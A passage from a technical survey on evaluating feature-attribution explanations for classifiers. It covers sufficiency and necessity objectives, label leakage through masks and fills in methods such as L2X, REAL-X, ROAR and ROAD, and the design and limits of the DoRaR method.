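Dabkowski and Gal combined the two objectives in 2017 but did not study how the combined solutions differ from the separate ones. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) does. Its definitions use the original output f(x) and the baseline v(∅), which is the average output with every feature removed:

- S is ε-sufficient if |f(x) − v(S)| ≤ ε.
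- S is ε-necessary if |v(Sᶜ) − v(∅)| ≤ ε.

This kind of necessity is stricter than the deletion objective because removing S must bring the output to within ε of the baseline. In the AND example, deleting x1 lowers the output to 0.5, but the baseline is 0.25. So x1 is not ε-necessary for any ε below 0.25, even though AND cannot output 1 unless x1 is 1.

The combined problem is to choose at most τ features that minimise

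α·|f(x) − v(S)| + (1 − α)·|v(Sᶜ) − v(∅)|.

The weight α runs from 0 (only necessity counts) to 1 (only sufficiency counts). For OR with α = 0.5, choosing x1 alone gives 0.125 and choosing both features gives 0.

Both terms are at least zero, so a low total limits each of them. If the total is ε, then S is (ε/α)-sufficient and (ε/(1 − α))-necessary. An α close to 0 or 1 gives almost no guarantee on one side. With α = 0.9 and a total of 0.05, for example, the kept features reproduce the output to within 0.056, but the output from the leftover features may differ from the baseline by as much as 0.5.

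A set is super-sufficient if it stays sufficient whatever features we add to it. A super-sufficient set A and a necessary set B must share a feature if f(x) and the baseline are more than 2ε apart. If they shared none, removing B would leave all of A in place, so the output would stay within ε of f(x). But because B is necessary, the output would also have to be within ε of the baseline, and it cannot be that close to both. If B is also super-necessary, meaning that every larger set containing B is necessary too, then the union of A and B is both sufficient and necessary. Because A and B overlap, the union has fewer features than their sizes added together.

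Real classifiers can violate the "super" condition. Kelly and Chockler found a set of pixels sufficient for "ladybug", but adding at most 20 pixels from the same photograph changed the prediction to "newt". In one of Watson and colleagues' reviews, the word "even" alone was enough for a negative label, but replacing only "choose" in the full text made the label positive, although "even" was still there. Both examples use constant fills, so off-distribution behaviour may be partly responsible. Fong and colleagues found that scores rose consistently with the size of the preserved region for 98.45% of ImageNet validation images. But they compared the best smooth region of each size, which is a much easier condition to meet than keeping the prediction stable under any addition.

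The 2024 paper also connects the combined problem to Shapley values by treating S and Sᶜ as two players in a game whose payoff is how closely the kept features reproduce f(x). The Shapley value of S is the average of the payoff S adds when no other features are kept (a preservation test) and the payoff lost when S is removed from the full input (a deletion test). With α = 0.5, this value is at least |f(x) − v(∅)| minus the combined score. For OR and S = {x1}, the bound is 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125, which is also the exact value.

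When the explained model outputs the true expected label and removed features are filled in conditionally on the kept ones, sufficiency means that the features outside S add little information about the label once S is known. Under the same conditions, necessity means that the features outside S provide little information about the label on their own.

### Experiments with the combined objective

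The 2024 paper first tested how much the weight α matters in a synthetic regression and in predicting whether a Californian earns more than $50,000, each with ten features. It solved the combined problem for 100 new examples, using conditional fill and different values of α. With three features allowed in the explanation, the chosen set changed steadily as the weight moved from necessity to sufficiency. With nine allowed in the regression, the set changed little until α passed 0.8 and then changed sharply. A two-sided method therefore has no single natural answer, and the choice of α needs as much justification as any other setting.

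The next experiment used a classifier that detects bleeding in brain scans. The sufficient masks covered one or two haemorrhages but never all of them, so a doctor who read such a mask as a map of the bleeding would miss some of it. The necessary masks covered at least part of every haemorrhage and were nearly identical to the combined masks.

The same experiment also shows a weakness in defining necessity as a return to baseline. In a scan with several haemorrhages, masking all of them brought the classifier's output to about 0.64, which is also its output for the mean image. The mask therefore counts as necessary, even though the output still indicates that bleeding is more likely than not. The mean image resembles no real scan, so the classifier's output for it may be an accident of training.

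The paper compared its masks with those from four existing attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, on 20 scans. Many of the existing methods found sufficient sets, but none found necessary ones. The comparison favours the paper's masks because its search directly optimises the quantities used to compare them.

For faces, the paper used generated fills to explain a classifier that detects smiles with about 94% accuracy. The sufficient mask covered only the mouth. But when the generator filled in the mouth from the rest of the face, it consistently produced another smile, so removing the mouth did not change the prediction. The necessary mask also had to include the dimples and eyes, and even then only half of the generated faces had no smile. The eyes are included at least partly because the generator can infer a smile from them, so their inclusion does not prove that the classifier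 uses them.

### Sufficiency and necessity as probabilities

Watson and colleagues give both ideas a probabilistic form. Take a condition c, such as "x1 = 1", and an output y. They define

probability of sufficiency = P(output is y | c holds)

probability of necessity = P(c holds | output is y)

They compare sufficiency and necessity to the precision and recall of a rule that predicts y whenever c holds. Over the four equally likely inputs, "x1 = 1" has a sufficiency of 1 for OR. Its necessity is 2/3, because one of the three inputs with an output of 1 has x1 = 0. For AND, the sufficiency is 1/2 and the necessity is 1.

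The probability of necessity also differs from a deletion test, which corresponds to the probability that the output is not y when c does not hold. Watson and colleagues treat this as how sufficient the absence of c is for the opposite output. For OR, this probability is 1/2, while the probability of necessity is 2/3. A claim that a feature is "necessary" can therefore mean at least three things: removing it lowers the output, removing it returns the output to baseline, or it is usually present when the output occurs.

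Their algorithm, LENS, lists sufficient conditions separately instead of merging both sides into one explanation. It tries conditions from simplest to most complex, estimates the sufficiency of each from samples, and keeps every minimal condition above a threshold. It then reports their joint necessity, which is how much of the outcome they cover together. For OR, it would list "x1 = 1" and "x2 = 1" separately with a joint necessity of 1, showing that either is enough. On 100 examples of German credit data with a threshold of 0.9, every LENS explanation met the threshold, while Anchors, a rival method, fell short on 14% of the examples. LENS has to consider every subset of features, so it cannot run on image pixels.

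A one-sided explanation is enough when someone only needs to know whether a decision would stand without the other features. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, choose at most k features that maximise v(S) under conditional fill. They prove that a high average also guarantees a stable decision. If T is the decision threshold and U is the highest output possible given the kept features, the probability that the decision stays the same is at least

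(v(S) − T)/(U − T).

In the earlier example with five fills for a dog's head, the average output was 0.70. With T = 0.5 and U = 1, the bound is 0.4. Four of the five fills (0.8) scored above 0.5, so the decision was more stable than the bound guaranteed.

### What each side requires of the generator

Suppose an explanation covers 10% of a photograph. The preservation test keeps that 10%, so the generator has to produce the other 90%. The deletion test removes the 10%, so the generator only has to produce that part.

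A large hole is harder to fill correctly than a small one because it has more plausible fills and its surroundings constrain them less. A dog's muzzle, for example, is compatible with many different bodies, backgrounds and other objects, and v(S) is an average over all of them. A generator that produces nearly the same scene every time, as inpainting GANs tend to do, can give a badly wrong estimate of this average even if the scene looks real.

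With deletion, the problem is instead that a good generator can restore the evidence from its surroundings, as in the smile example. The removed region therefore has to grow until the surroundings no longer reveal the evidence, and by then it may no longer be small.

Chang and colleagues ran FIDO with each objective and saw more artifacts with deletion than with preservation. The artifacts were worst when they filled the removed region with the dataset mean. They judged this by eye from example maps. Based only on the size of the removed region, we would expect the opposite, because preservation removes more of the image and so should cause more off-distribution error.

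Their explanation is that deletion is too easy to optimise. An ImageNet classifier chooses among 1,000 classes, so a search can lower the score for "dog" by raising the score of any of the 999 others. Many small, meaningless changes to an image do this, and adversarial examples work the same way. Preservation has to keep the score of one particular class high, which accidental patterns are less likely to do. Chang and colleagues add that background texture may also be easier for a generator to fit.

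The search matters as much as the average quality of the fill. If one mask in a thousand makes the classifier respond erratically, a method that averages over random masks will rarely encounter one. But a method that searches 100,000 masks for the lowest score will have about a hundred among its candidates, and each may score lower than a mask that really hides the dog.

Earlier work had met the same problem. Fong and Vedaldi reported that the deletion objective was "strongly attracted" to artifacts. One mask added swirls along the rim of a cup, and another added sharp patterns to the sky instead of deleting the pole that the classifier had recognised. Such artifacts arose more easily with constant and noise fills than with blur. To counter them, Fong and Vedaldi shifted the mask slightly at random and used the coarse grid and smoothness penalty that FIDO later adopted. Dabkowski and Gal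 showed a nearly invisible mask that stopped a classifier from recognising a tabby cat. They trained a network to produce masks and switched randomly between blur and noisy colours as the fill, so that the network could not adapt to either.

Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, also trained a network to produce masks for ImageNet. Deletion alone performed "extremely poorly" when the classifier was fixed, while preservation and deletion together performed best. Combined with preservation, a deletion objective that lowered the probability of the correct class gave a localisation error of 38.0%. Making the classifier uncertain across all classes instead reduced the error to 35.7%, perhaps because the search could no longer succeed by making the classifier confident in a wrong class. As with FIDO, localisation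 error is only indirect evidence about the explanations.

These results suggest that adding a deletion objective can add off-distribution error as well as information, though none of these experiments measured the error with and without that objective. If a mask already covers the dog in a photograph, adding a few stray pixels barely changes its size or its preservation score. If deleting those pixels happens to push the classifier towards another class, the combined score improves and the pixels become part of the explanation. The preservation objective does rule out a mask made entirely of stray pixels, since they would not look like a dog on their own. This could explain why deletion failed alone in Phang and colleagues' experiments but helped when combined with preservation.

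The same risk applies to DoRaR's two-sided loss, although DoRaR also trains its generator. The risk is smaller when two-sided tests only score an explanation that another method has already produced, because the features were not selected to exploit the deletion test. The sufficiency and sensitivity measures that Sridhar and colleagues describe are used this way.

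## How can a mask or a fill give away the answer?

The searches described so far score masks with a fixed model, and they can exploit its odd responses to strange inputs. Retraining the model on masked inputs removes that weakness but creates another. Suppose we train two networks together on images of handwritten digits. A selector sees the whole image and chooses one pixel to keep. A predictor receives that pixel, with every other pixel set to zero, and predicts the digit. One pixel's brightness reveals almost nothing about the digit, but the selector can encode the digit in the pixel's position. If it keeps the top-left pixel for a 3 and the neighbouring pixel for a 4, the predictor can learn this code and ignore the pixel's value. This is label leakage, in which the shape of the mask, or the fill, reveals the answer.

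### Selectors and predictors trained together

Three attribution methods, L2X, INVASE and VIBI, train a selector and a predictor together. They are attractive because a trained selector can explain a new input quickly, in a single pass. As in Counterfactual Training, the predictor trains on masked inputs, so they fall within its training distribution. But here the selector chooses the masks, so the predictor also learns any pattern in them that helps it predict the label.

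*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that L2X classified digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel, close to the 97.8% of a network that saw the whole image. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (Qin, Amariucai and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DoRaR, reports 72% accuracy for VIBI from one pixel in an irrelevant part of the image.

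Such codes can be optimal, not just accidents of training, when the objective penalizes kept features. Jethani and colleagues proved that if the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under this penalty keeps at most one feature per input, and the position of that feature identifies the class.

Leakage can also hide a single important feature. Troponin is a blood marker of heart injury. In a patient with chest pain, an abnormal troponin result makes heart imaging the best guide to the risk of death, while a normal result may make a chest X-ray more useful. A selector can keep the heart image when troponin is abnormal and the X-ray when it is normal. The predictor can then infer the troponin result from which image was kept, so the selector can always leave troponin out, even though it mattered for every patient.

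Jethani and colleagues tested this on three synthetic datasets in which the sign of one variable decides which other variables determine the label. INVASE kept this switch variable for only 38–47% of inputs, and L2X for 24–62%. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, repeated the test and got about 51% for INVASE and 58% for L2X. They explain that a value near half is natural when the fill is zero, because the selector can keep the variable when it is negative and drop it when it is positive, so that a zero in its place indicates a positive value. INVASE found 83–90% of the relevant features on these datasets, and correcting only its omissions of the switch variable raised this to at least 99.8%.

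### Training the predictor on random masks

REAL-X, the remedy that Jethani and colleagues propose, trains the predictor on random masks instead of the selector's, with a coin flip deciding whether to keep each feature. These masks contain no information about the label, so the predictor can learn only from the kept values. The selector then learns to choose a few features that let this predictor perform well. EVAL-X scores any method's selections with a predictor trained the same way.

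| Method, on handwritten digits | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X (one pixel) | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's 11.4% is no better than answering "1" for every image. Jethani and colleagues also asked two radiologists to rank four methods' explanations of 50 chest X-rays. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, compared with 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X.

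EVAL-X is somewhat biased toward REAL-X because the two use the same training recipe. EVAL-X is also least reliable for small explanations. Its training masks are drawn by coin flips, which keep about 392 of an image's 784 pixels and almost never fewer than 340, so a mask that keeps only 50 is unlike those used in training. More generally, Ellinson and colleagues object that the predictor has to perform well on exponentially many subsets of the features.

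Qin and colleagues add that REAL-X finds the features that matter to its own predictor, which may differ from those that matter to the explained model. Training the predictor to reproduce the explained model's outputs instead of the true labels would reduce this problem. With enough data and capacity, such a predictor would estimate v(K) without a generator.

### A formal definition of leakage through the mask

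Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define this kind of leakage for any method. Suppose the method keeps the features v, which have the values a. The explanation is "encoding" if, for some explanations that actually occur,

P(label | x_v = a, and the method chose v) ≠ P(label | x_v = a).

In words, knowing that the method chose these features says more about the label than their values do.

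Their example has three fair coins, a, b and c. With 90% probability, the label copies a if c = 1 and b if c = 0. The explanation keeps only the coin that c selects. If we know only that a = 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.7, because we don't know whether a is the relevant coin. If we also know that the method chose a, then c must be 1 and the probability rises to 0.9. The explanation therefore encodes c without showing it.

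EVAL-X scores an explanation by the average log-probability of the true label given only the kept values. STRIPE-X, the score that Puli and colleagues propose, subtracts a penalty for the extra information in the choice of features. The penalty is the mutual information between that choice and the label, given the kept values. With natural logarithms and the weight of 20 that they used, the coin example gives:

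| Explanation | EVAL-X | Penalty before weighting | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep c and the coin it points to | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Keep only the coin c points to | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.48 |
| Always keep a | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| Always keep c | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

EVAL-X gives its best score to an explanation that hides nothing. But if we allow only one feature, it scores the encoding explanation above both non-encoding ones. Puli and colleagues call EVAL-X a "weak" detector for this reason. A "strong" detector ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one, and they prove that STRIPE-X meets this standard if the penalty's weight is large enough. This ranking is debatable because it places "always keep c", which reveals nothing about the label, above an explanation that picks the right coin every time. STRIPE-X also has to estimate the penalty with learned models, and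 a large weight magnifies their errors.

When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one feature, it still gave the encoding explanation for at least 80% of inputs in a simulation like the coin example, and for every image in a test with photographs of cats and dogs. Random masks stop the predictor from reading the mask, but the selector still receives the whole input and can base its choice on features that it leaves out. In Jethani and colleagues' synthetic tests, where REAL-X could keep more features, it always kept the switch variable.

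Encoding can occur without joint training. Puli and colleagues gave short reviews to the language model Llama 3. Each review used one adjective to describe the writer's day and another to describe a film, and some ended with an instruction to swap the adjectives. They asked Llama 3 for the sentiment about the film and all the words it had relied on. In over 70% of cases, it listed the correct adjective but not the sentence that determined which adjective was correct.

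Attributions computed for the true label can also leak that label. *Don't be fooled* (2023) found that features chosen this way predicted the label better than the full input did, and traced most of the improvement to leakage. Methods that explain the whole predicted distribution, instead of one class, did not show this leakage.

### Leakage in retraining tests

Hooker and colleagues' test, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), removes the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest from every image and trains a new model on the results. A larger fall in accuracy is taken as a sign of a better attribution. Retraining brings the masked images into the model's training distribution, but the new model can also learn from the masks. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, and a perfect attribution method removes exactly the object. The new model can infer the answer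 from the position of the hole, so accuracy doesn't fall and ROAR gives the perfect method a bad score.

ROAR can also fail in the other direction. In the coin example, removing only the coin that c points to leaves no information about the label, so the encoding explanation gets the best possible score. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) proves that processing an attribution can improve its ROAR score while removing all its information about the model it is meant to explain.

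Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, separate the information in the mask from the information in the pixels. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the image after removal and filling. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′),

where I(A; B) is the information that A and B share. The left side limits how accurate the retrained model can be. The test is meant to measure I(x′; C | M), which is what the pixels reveal about the class beyond the mask. I(M; C) is what the mask reveals by itself. I(M; C | x′) is what the mask would add for someone who already has the filled image. If the fill makes the mask obvious, the mask adds nothing further, this last term is zero, and all the mask's information counts towards the score. If the fill hides the mask well, the two mask terms nearly cancel.

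The mask term can be large. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Rong and colleagues trained a network on masks alone, without any pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. A second small network could identify almost perfectly which pixels had been filled with a constant value.

Their remedy, Remove and Debias (ROAD), sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. Where missing pixels touch, ROAD solves for them together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot detect the exact averaging.

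Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by removing either the most or the least important pixels first. With a constant fill and retraining, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01. With ROAD's fill, the correlation rose to 0.61. Correlations between rankings with and without retraining also rose, from 0.15 and 0.09 for the two removal orders with the constant fill to 0.84 and 0.94 with ROAD's. They therefore dropped the retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33. The closer agreement suggests that visible masks had caused much of the disagreement, though it doesn't prove that either test is right. Qin and colleagues object that averaging neighbours, as ROAD does, doesn't work when very few pixels remain. Researchers still use ROAD to check for leakage, for example in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*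 (2026).

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues found a leak that hiding the mask would not stop (*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, 2025, presented at AAAI 2026). Suppose pointed ears appear in 80% of cat photographs and 40% of dog photographs, and the two classes are equally common. In a cat photograph the ears support the prediction, so ROAR removes them. In a dog photograph they count against "dog", so they get a negative score and stay. Removal therefore raises the share of dogs among the photographs that show pointed ears from a third to 100%.

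Cai and colleagues propose ranking features by the absolute value of their scores, or keeping the top-ranked features instead of removing them. With 90% of the pixels removed, three gradient-based attribution methods did worse than random under ROAR. Integrated Gradients consistently came first when the top features were kept. Fine-tuning only the model's final layer on a tenth of the data made the test about 100 times faster than with full retraining.

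Theory had led them to expect Integrated Gradients to rank first, and they take its first place as support for the new test, which is partly circular. The test also keeps a few pixels on a fixed background, the same setting in which L2X's predictor learned to infer the class from the mask. A mask that reveals the class would raise an attribution's score in this test. Freezing most of the model should make it harder to learn to use such a mask but does not rule it out.

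### When the fill redraws what was removed

A fill can leak class information even if the explained model is fixed and never trained on masks. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, covered part of a freight car with a grey patch, and its class probability fell from 0.83 to 0.39. When an inpainting GAN completed the car in the same region, the probability fell less. The hidden part therefore looks less important with the GAN fill, although the classifier may have relied on it.

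The same thing can shrink an explanation under a preservation objective. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, keeping a small part of a goose preserved the score after the GAN filled in the rest. Agarwal and Nguyen found that when the same kind of GAN filled in the background around a bird, it added feathers and beaks. Such a background can add evidence for "bird" beyond what the kept pixels provide.

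Redrawing is acceptable when the kept pixels determine the rest, as with the electrocardiogram leads, but it becomes leakage when the generator draws the car more often than the kept pixels warrant.

The problem is smaller when the mask covers the whole object. Agarwal and Nguyen masked the entire bird in 1,000 photographs. A classifier recognised 92.3% of the original photographs and 8.9% after inpainting, compared with 26.4% after blurring, 13.3% with a grey fill and 4.4% with noise. An attribution method that removes small patches doesn't get this benefit, because most of the object remains visible.

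One check is to repeat the analysis with a different generator. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) replaced a diffusion model with a GAN for 1,306 scenes with an object removed, and its main findings held. Prompting the generator for a different class, as in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, discourages it from redrawing what was removed.

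### Hiding the mask or hiding the answer

To hide the mask, a fill has to match its surroundings, so it restores whatever they reveal about the missing content. A fill that ignores the surroundings doesn't restore this information, but the mismatch can expose the mask. With the two features that are always equal, a conditional fill hides the mask but puts the removed value back. If both features are 1, replacing the first with zero produces the impossible input (0,1), which reveals the mask. A marginal fill puts the removed value back half the time and produces an impossible input the other half.

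Ellinson and colleagues accept this compromise in Hide&Seek, which trains a selector and predictor together but uses marginal fill. In their tests, Hide&Seek identified the switch variable for over 99.4% of inputs on average, even when every pair of features had a correlation of 0.9. A predictor could exploit this fill only by learning which combinations of values are unnatural, which is much harder than recognising a zero.

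They also argue that a conditional fill makes leakage impossible in theory, because the predictor cannot tell original values from replacements. This prevents the predictor from inferring the mask, but a selector can still leak the answer through its choice of which features to keep, as with the pointed ears. Suppose one feature is a coin flip unrelated to a yes-or-no label. If the selector keeps the coin only when it matches the label and otherwise lets the fill flip it again, the coin will match the label 75% of the time, so an irrelevant feature predicts the label even though every filled input looks ordinary.

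More realistic fills can still reduce leakage in retraining tests. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) uses a diffusion model to move altered images back towards the data manifold. Without this step, the retrained model learned class information from unnatural traces in the images, and the test barely distinguished between attribution methods. The step is slow and can miss smooth, large-scale traces. Cai and colleagues object to generated fills in such tests because the evaluator can no longer control precisely what changes.

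A fixed explained model can't learn a code, but a generator trained together with the selector could. The generator could draw a realistic 3 whenever the selector keeps the top-left pixel, and the fixed classifier would correctly recognise the drawing. DoRaR trains its generators together with its selector, so its defence against leakage has to come from the rest of its training objective.

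## How does Double-sided Remove and Reconstruct work?

DoRaR trains a selector, F, and two generators, G1 and G2. F chooses a fixed number of features. G1 rebuilds a complete input from the chosen features, and G2 rebuilds one from the remaining features. The model being explained stays frozen and classifies both rebuilt inputs. Qin and colleagues later published the method in *Neural Networks*, Volume 173 (2024), according to the bibliography dblp.

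Reconstruction is meant to keep off-distribution inputs away from the explained model, and the second side to prevent label leakage through the mask. Qin, Amariucai and colleagues (2024) describe the same two purposes in *Improving behavior based authentication against adversarial attack using XAI*, where they use an extended version of the selector to find the mouse movements that best identify a computer user.

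### From one input to two reconstructions

The user first decides how many units F should select and how large each unit is. For handwritten digits, Qin and colleagues divide each image of 28 by 28 pixels into 49 chunks of 4 by 4 pixels and select between 4 and 24 of them. Each training step processes a batch of images. For one image x, it runs as follows:

1. F gives every chunk a probability and turns the probabilities into a mask M, with values near 1 for the selected chunks and near 0 for the others.
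2. The method draws a noise image E. Each pixel of E takes the value of that same pixel in a randomly chosen training image, independently of the other pixels.
3. It builds two filled images, x₁ = M·x + (1 − M)·E and x₂ = (1 − M)·x + M·E. The first contains the selected chunks and the second contains the rest.
4. The generators produce the reconstructions r₁ = G1(x₁) and r₂ = G2(x₂).
5. The explained model f classifies r₁ and r₂.

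Picking the top n chunks gives no gradient, so DoRaR uses the Gumbel-softmax relaxation, which extends FIDO's smooth coin flip to a choice among many options. If chunk j has probability p_j, the relaxation draws u_j uniformly between 0 and 1, sets g_j = −log(−log u_j), and computes

w_j = exp((log p_j + g_j)/τ) / Σ_k exp((log p_k + g_k)/τ).

When the temperature τ is small, one w_j is close to 1 and the others are close to 0. In the version that L2X introduced, the selector repeats this draw n times and gives each chunk the largest of its n values. During training, a chunk with a mask value of 0.9 still passes 10% of its brightness to x₂. The two sides are completely separate only after training, when the top n chunks get a value of exactly 1.

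The generators are simple; for digits, each has two fully connected layers of 784 units. Neither receives the mask or a random code, so E is the only source of variation for a given image and mask. Both generate the whole image, including the selected chunks. In DoRaR, the explained model therefore receives only G1's reconstruction of the kept pixels, whereas the conditional fills described earlier leave those pixels unchanged.

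### Four losses and three updates

Let y be the explained model's prediction for the original image. DoRaR computes four losses and averages them over the batch:

- l1 is the mean absolute difference between the pixels of x and r₁.
- l2 is the mean absolute difference between the pixels of x and r₂.
- l3 is the cross-entropy −Σ y log f(r₁), which is low when f gives r₁ the same class as x.
- l4 is the cross-entropy −Σ y log f(r₂), which does the same for r₂.

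Because y comes from the explained model and not from the true labels, the selector learns about that model's predictions, including its mistakes. Each network then takes a gradient step on its own objective:

G1 minimises l3 + β·l1

G2 minimises l4 + β·l2

F minimises (1 − α)(l3 + β·l1) − α(l4 + β·l2)

F and G1 are both trained to make r₁ resemble x and get the same prediction. F and G2 are trained against each other. G2 learns to restore the image and its class from the leftover chunks, while F learns to leave chunks from which G2 cannot do so.

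Qin and colleagues set β to 1 and α to the share of units selected. They chose these settings after comparing each side's accuracy on the digits for four values of α and five values of β, from 0 to 10.

This choice of α gives the second side little weight when the explanation is small. Suppose f gives r₁ a probability of 0.9 for the original class. If F's mask lowers the probability for r₂ from 0.9 to 0.2, l4 rises by 1.50. That improves F's objective by only 0.12 with 4 of 49 chunks selected, compared with 0.74 with 24 selected.

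Training F against G2 has an advantage over the deletion objectives described earlier. FIDO's deletion search can succeed with a few stray pixels that happen to confuse the classifier. In DoRaR, G2 is trained to restore the original class and can learn to replace those pixels. However, if G2 is too small or too poorly trained to use evidence in the leftover chunks, training rewards F as if it had removed that evidence. Because l4 has no upper limit, it could also dominate F's training if G2 lags behind.

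Training requires access to more than the explained model's outputs, because the gradients of l3 and l4 have to pass through the model to reach the generators. Qin and colleagues nonetheless list DoRaR as a method that does not need the model's parameters. After training, explaining a new input requires only F.

### Why reconstruct at all?

Qin and colleagues use points with a horizontal and a vertical feature to explain the purpose of reconstruction. The horizontal feature separates red points from blue ones. The classifier's boundary is reliable only where the data lie.

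Suppose we keep the horizontal feature and replace the vertical one with zero. All the points move into the unreliable region, where the red ones land on the wrong side of the boundary. Accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, so the vertical feature looks essential even though it does not separate the classes.

Adding a generator changes this result, and F learns to select the horizontal feature. Given only that feature, G1 can add the same suitable vertical value to every point, which moves the points back to where the boundary is reliable. If G1 receives only the vertical feature, it cannot distinguish which points should be red, so no choice of horizontal value restores the accuracy.

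The example works because G1 computes r₁ from x₁ alone, so r₁ cannot contain more information about the class than x₁ does. F and G1 could still share a code, because x₁ can also reveal the shape of the mask. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023) warns of such shared codes in text models. DoRaR adds the second side to counter them.

### How the second side is meant to stop leakage

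An earlier method for text also used a second side for this purpose. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) considers a selector that keeps the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. A predictor can infer the label from the word's position, but the real evidence is still among the unselected words. The paper therefore adds a third network that predicts the label from those words, and trains the selector to make this network fail.

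Adding the third network helped. In one experiment on beer reviews, the selector also received a predicted label as input, which makes a code especially easy to learn. Without the third network, the leftover words predicted the sentiment with 85.8% accuracy. Training against it lowered this to 73.6%, while accuracy from the selected words fell only from 87.0% to 85.3%. The leftover words still predicted the sentiment much better than chance, so the selector had not captured all the evidence. On another set of reviews, the share of selected words that matched human annotations rose from 68% to 86%.

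The 2019 method also limits the contest in two ways that DoRaR does not. Its selector gains nothing more once the gap between the two predictors' losses reaches a set margin. To keep training stable, it also trains on accuracy, which cannot exceed 100%.

DoRaR fills the removed features with noise as another defence. Qin and colleagues show that selected chunks are harder to spot against this noise than against a blurred or average background. They avoid a perfect inpainter because its fill would add information about the class.

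The noise should work well against codes in the corners of digit images. Those pixels are black in every training image, so the noise there is black too, and x₁ looks the same whether or not F selected a corner. The noise should work less well near the centre, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other and real chunks are often completely dark. If each of a chunk's 16 pixels is dark in half the training images, independent noise makes the whole chunk dark only once in 65,536 draws. A network could therefore learn that a completely dark chunk was selected.

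### The information argument

Qin and colleagues support the second side with an argument based on mutual information. Let C be the class. Following the decomposition that Rong and colleagues used, the information in the first filled image is

I(x₁; C) = I(x₁; C | M) + leak₁, where leak₁ = I(M; C) − I(M; C | x₁).

The first term comes from the selected values and the second from the mask. The same formula holds for x₂, with leak₂ in place of leak₁. DoRaR looks for a mask that makes I(x₁; C) high and I(x₂; C) low. If the noise contains no class information, the difference between them equals

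2·I(x₁; C | M) − I(x₁; x₂; C | M) − t + leak₁ − leak₂.

The term I(x₁; x₂; C | M) is the class information that the selected and leftover values share, and t = I(x; C | M) is the class information in the whole image beyond what the mask provides. Qin and colleagues treat t as a constant. They conclude that the second side doubles the weight on the selected values and largely removes the reward for leakage. They argue that leak₁ and leak₂ approach the same limit and cancel when the mask is easy to see.

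The cancellation needs a further condition. The definitions give

leak₁ − leak₂ = I(M; C | x₂) − I(M; C | x₁),

so the terms cancel only if the mask would add equally much to both filled images. In practice, both generators must also be equally good at reading it. Suppose the mask reveals a yes-or-no label completely, which is 1 bit of information. If G1 recovers the whole bit from the mask and G2 recovers only 0.2 bits, a net reward of 0.8 bits for leakage remains.

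Nothing in DoRaR makes the generators equally good at this. G1 receives a few clean chunks surrounded by noise, while G2 receives a clean image with a few noisy chunks. Training may even widen the gap, because F benefits from a code that only G1 can decode. But when the leftover chunks clearly show the digit, G2 does not need the mask, so such a code gives F no advantage on the second side.

Treating t as a constant is also a mistake. F computes the mask from the image, so t = I(x; C) − I(M; C), which shrinks as the mask reveals more. If the mask reveals the class completely, t is zero. We can see the effect by comparing three explanations of a digit, where H is the information needed to identify the class:

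| What F selects | I(x₁; C) | I(x₂; C) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant pixels whose positions encode the digit | H | H | 0 |
| Real evidence, with enough left over to identify the digit | H | H | 0 |
| All the evidence | H | 0 | H |

With t fixed at H, the formula would give the code a difference of −H and make it look worse than real evidence, but the true difference is 0 in both cases. The second side therefore penalises a code only if some other selection of the same size would leave G2 with less evidence. Four chunks may be too few to hide a digit, so the noise may have to provide most of the protection for small explanations.

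### A code that both sides reward

The second side also misses codes that use the relevant feature but hide the reason for choosing it. In the example with three coins, the label usually copies a if c = 1 and b if c = 0, and the encoding explanation keeps only the coin that c selects. The mask alone carries no information about the label, so by the argument above there is no leakage when the mask is visible, and all the information is attributed to the selected value.

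Puli and colleagues proved that FRESH, another test of the leftover features, has the same flaw as ROAR and gives this explanation the best possible score. FRESH deletes the selected features instead of masking them, so information in the shape of the mask cannot explain the flaw.

We can apply DoRaR's objective to the same example. Suppose F may select one coin, so α = 1/3, and the generators are flexible enough to reach the lowest possible prediction losses. The noise hides the mask perfectly here, because a random coin looks just like a real one. Leaving out the reconstruction losses gives:

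| Coin selected | l3 | l4 | F's objective (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin that c points to | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Always a | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Always c | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

F selects the encoding explanation because it scores better on both sides. A larger explanation would fix this case. If F could select two coins, it could also show c, which would lower l3 to 0.33 and keep l4 at its maximum of 0.69.

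### Are the reconstructions realistic?

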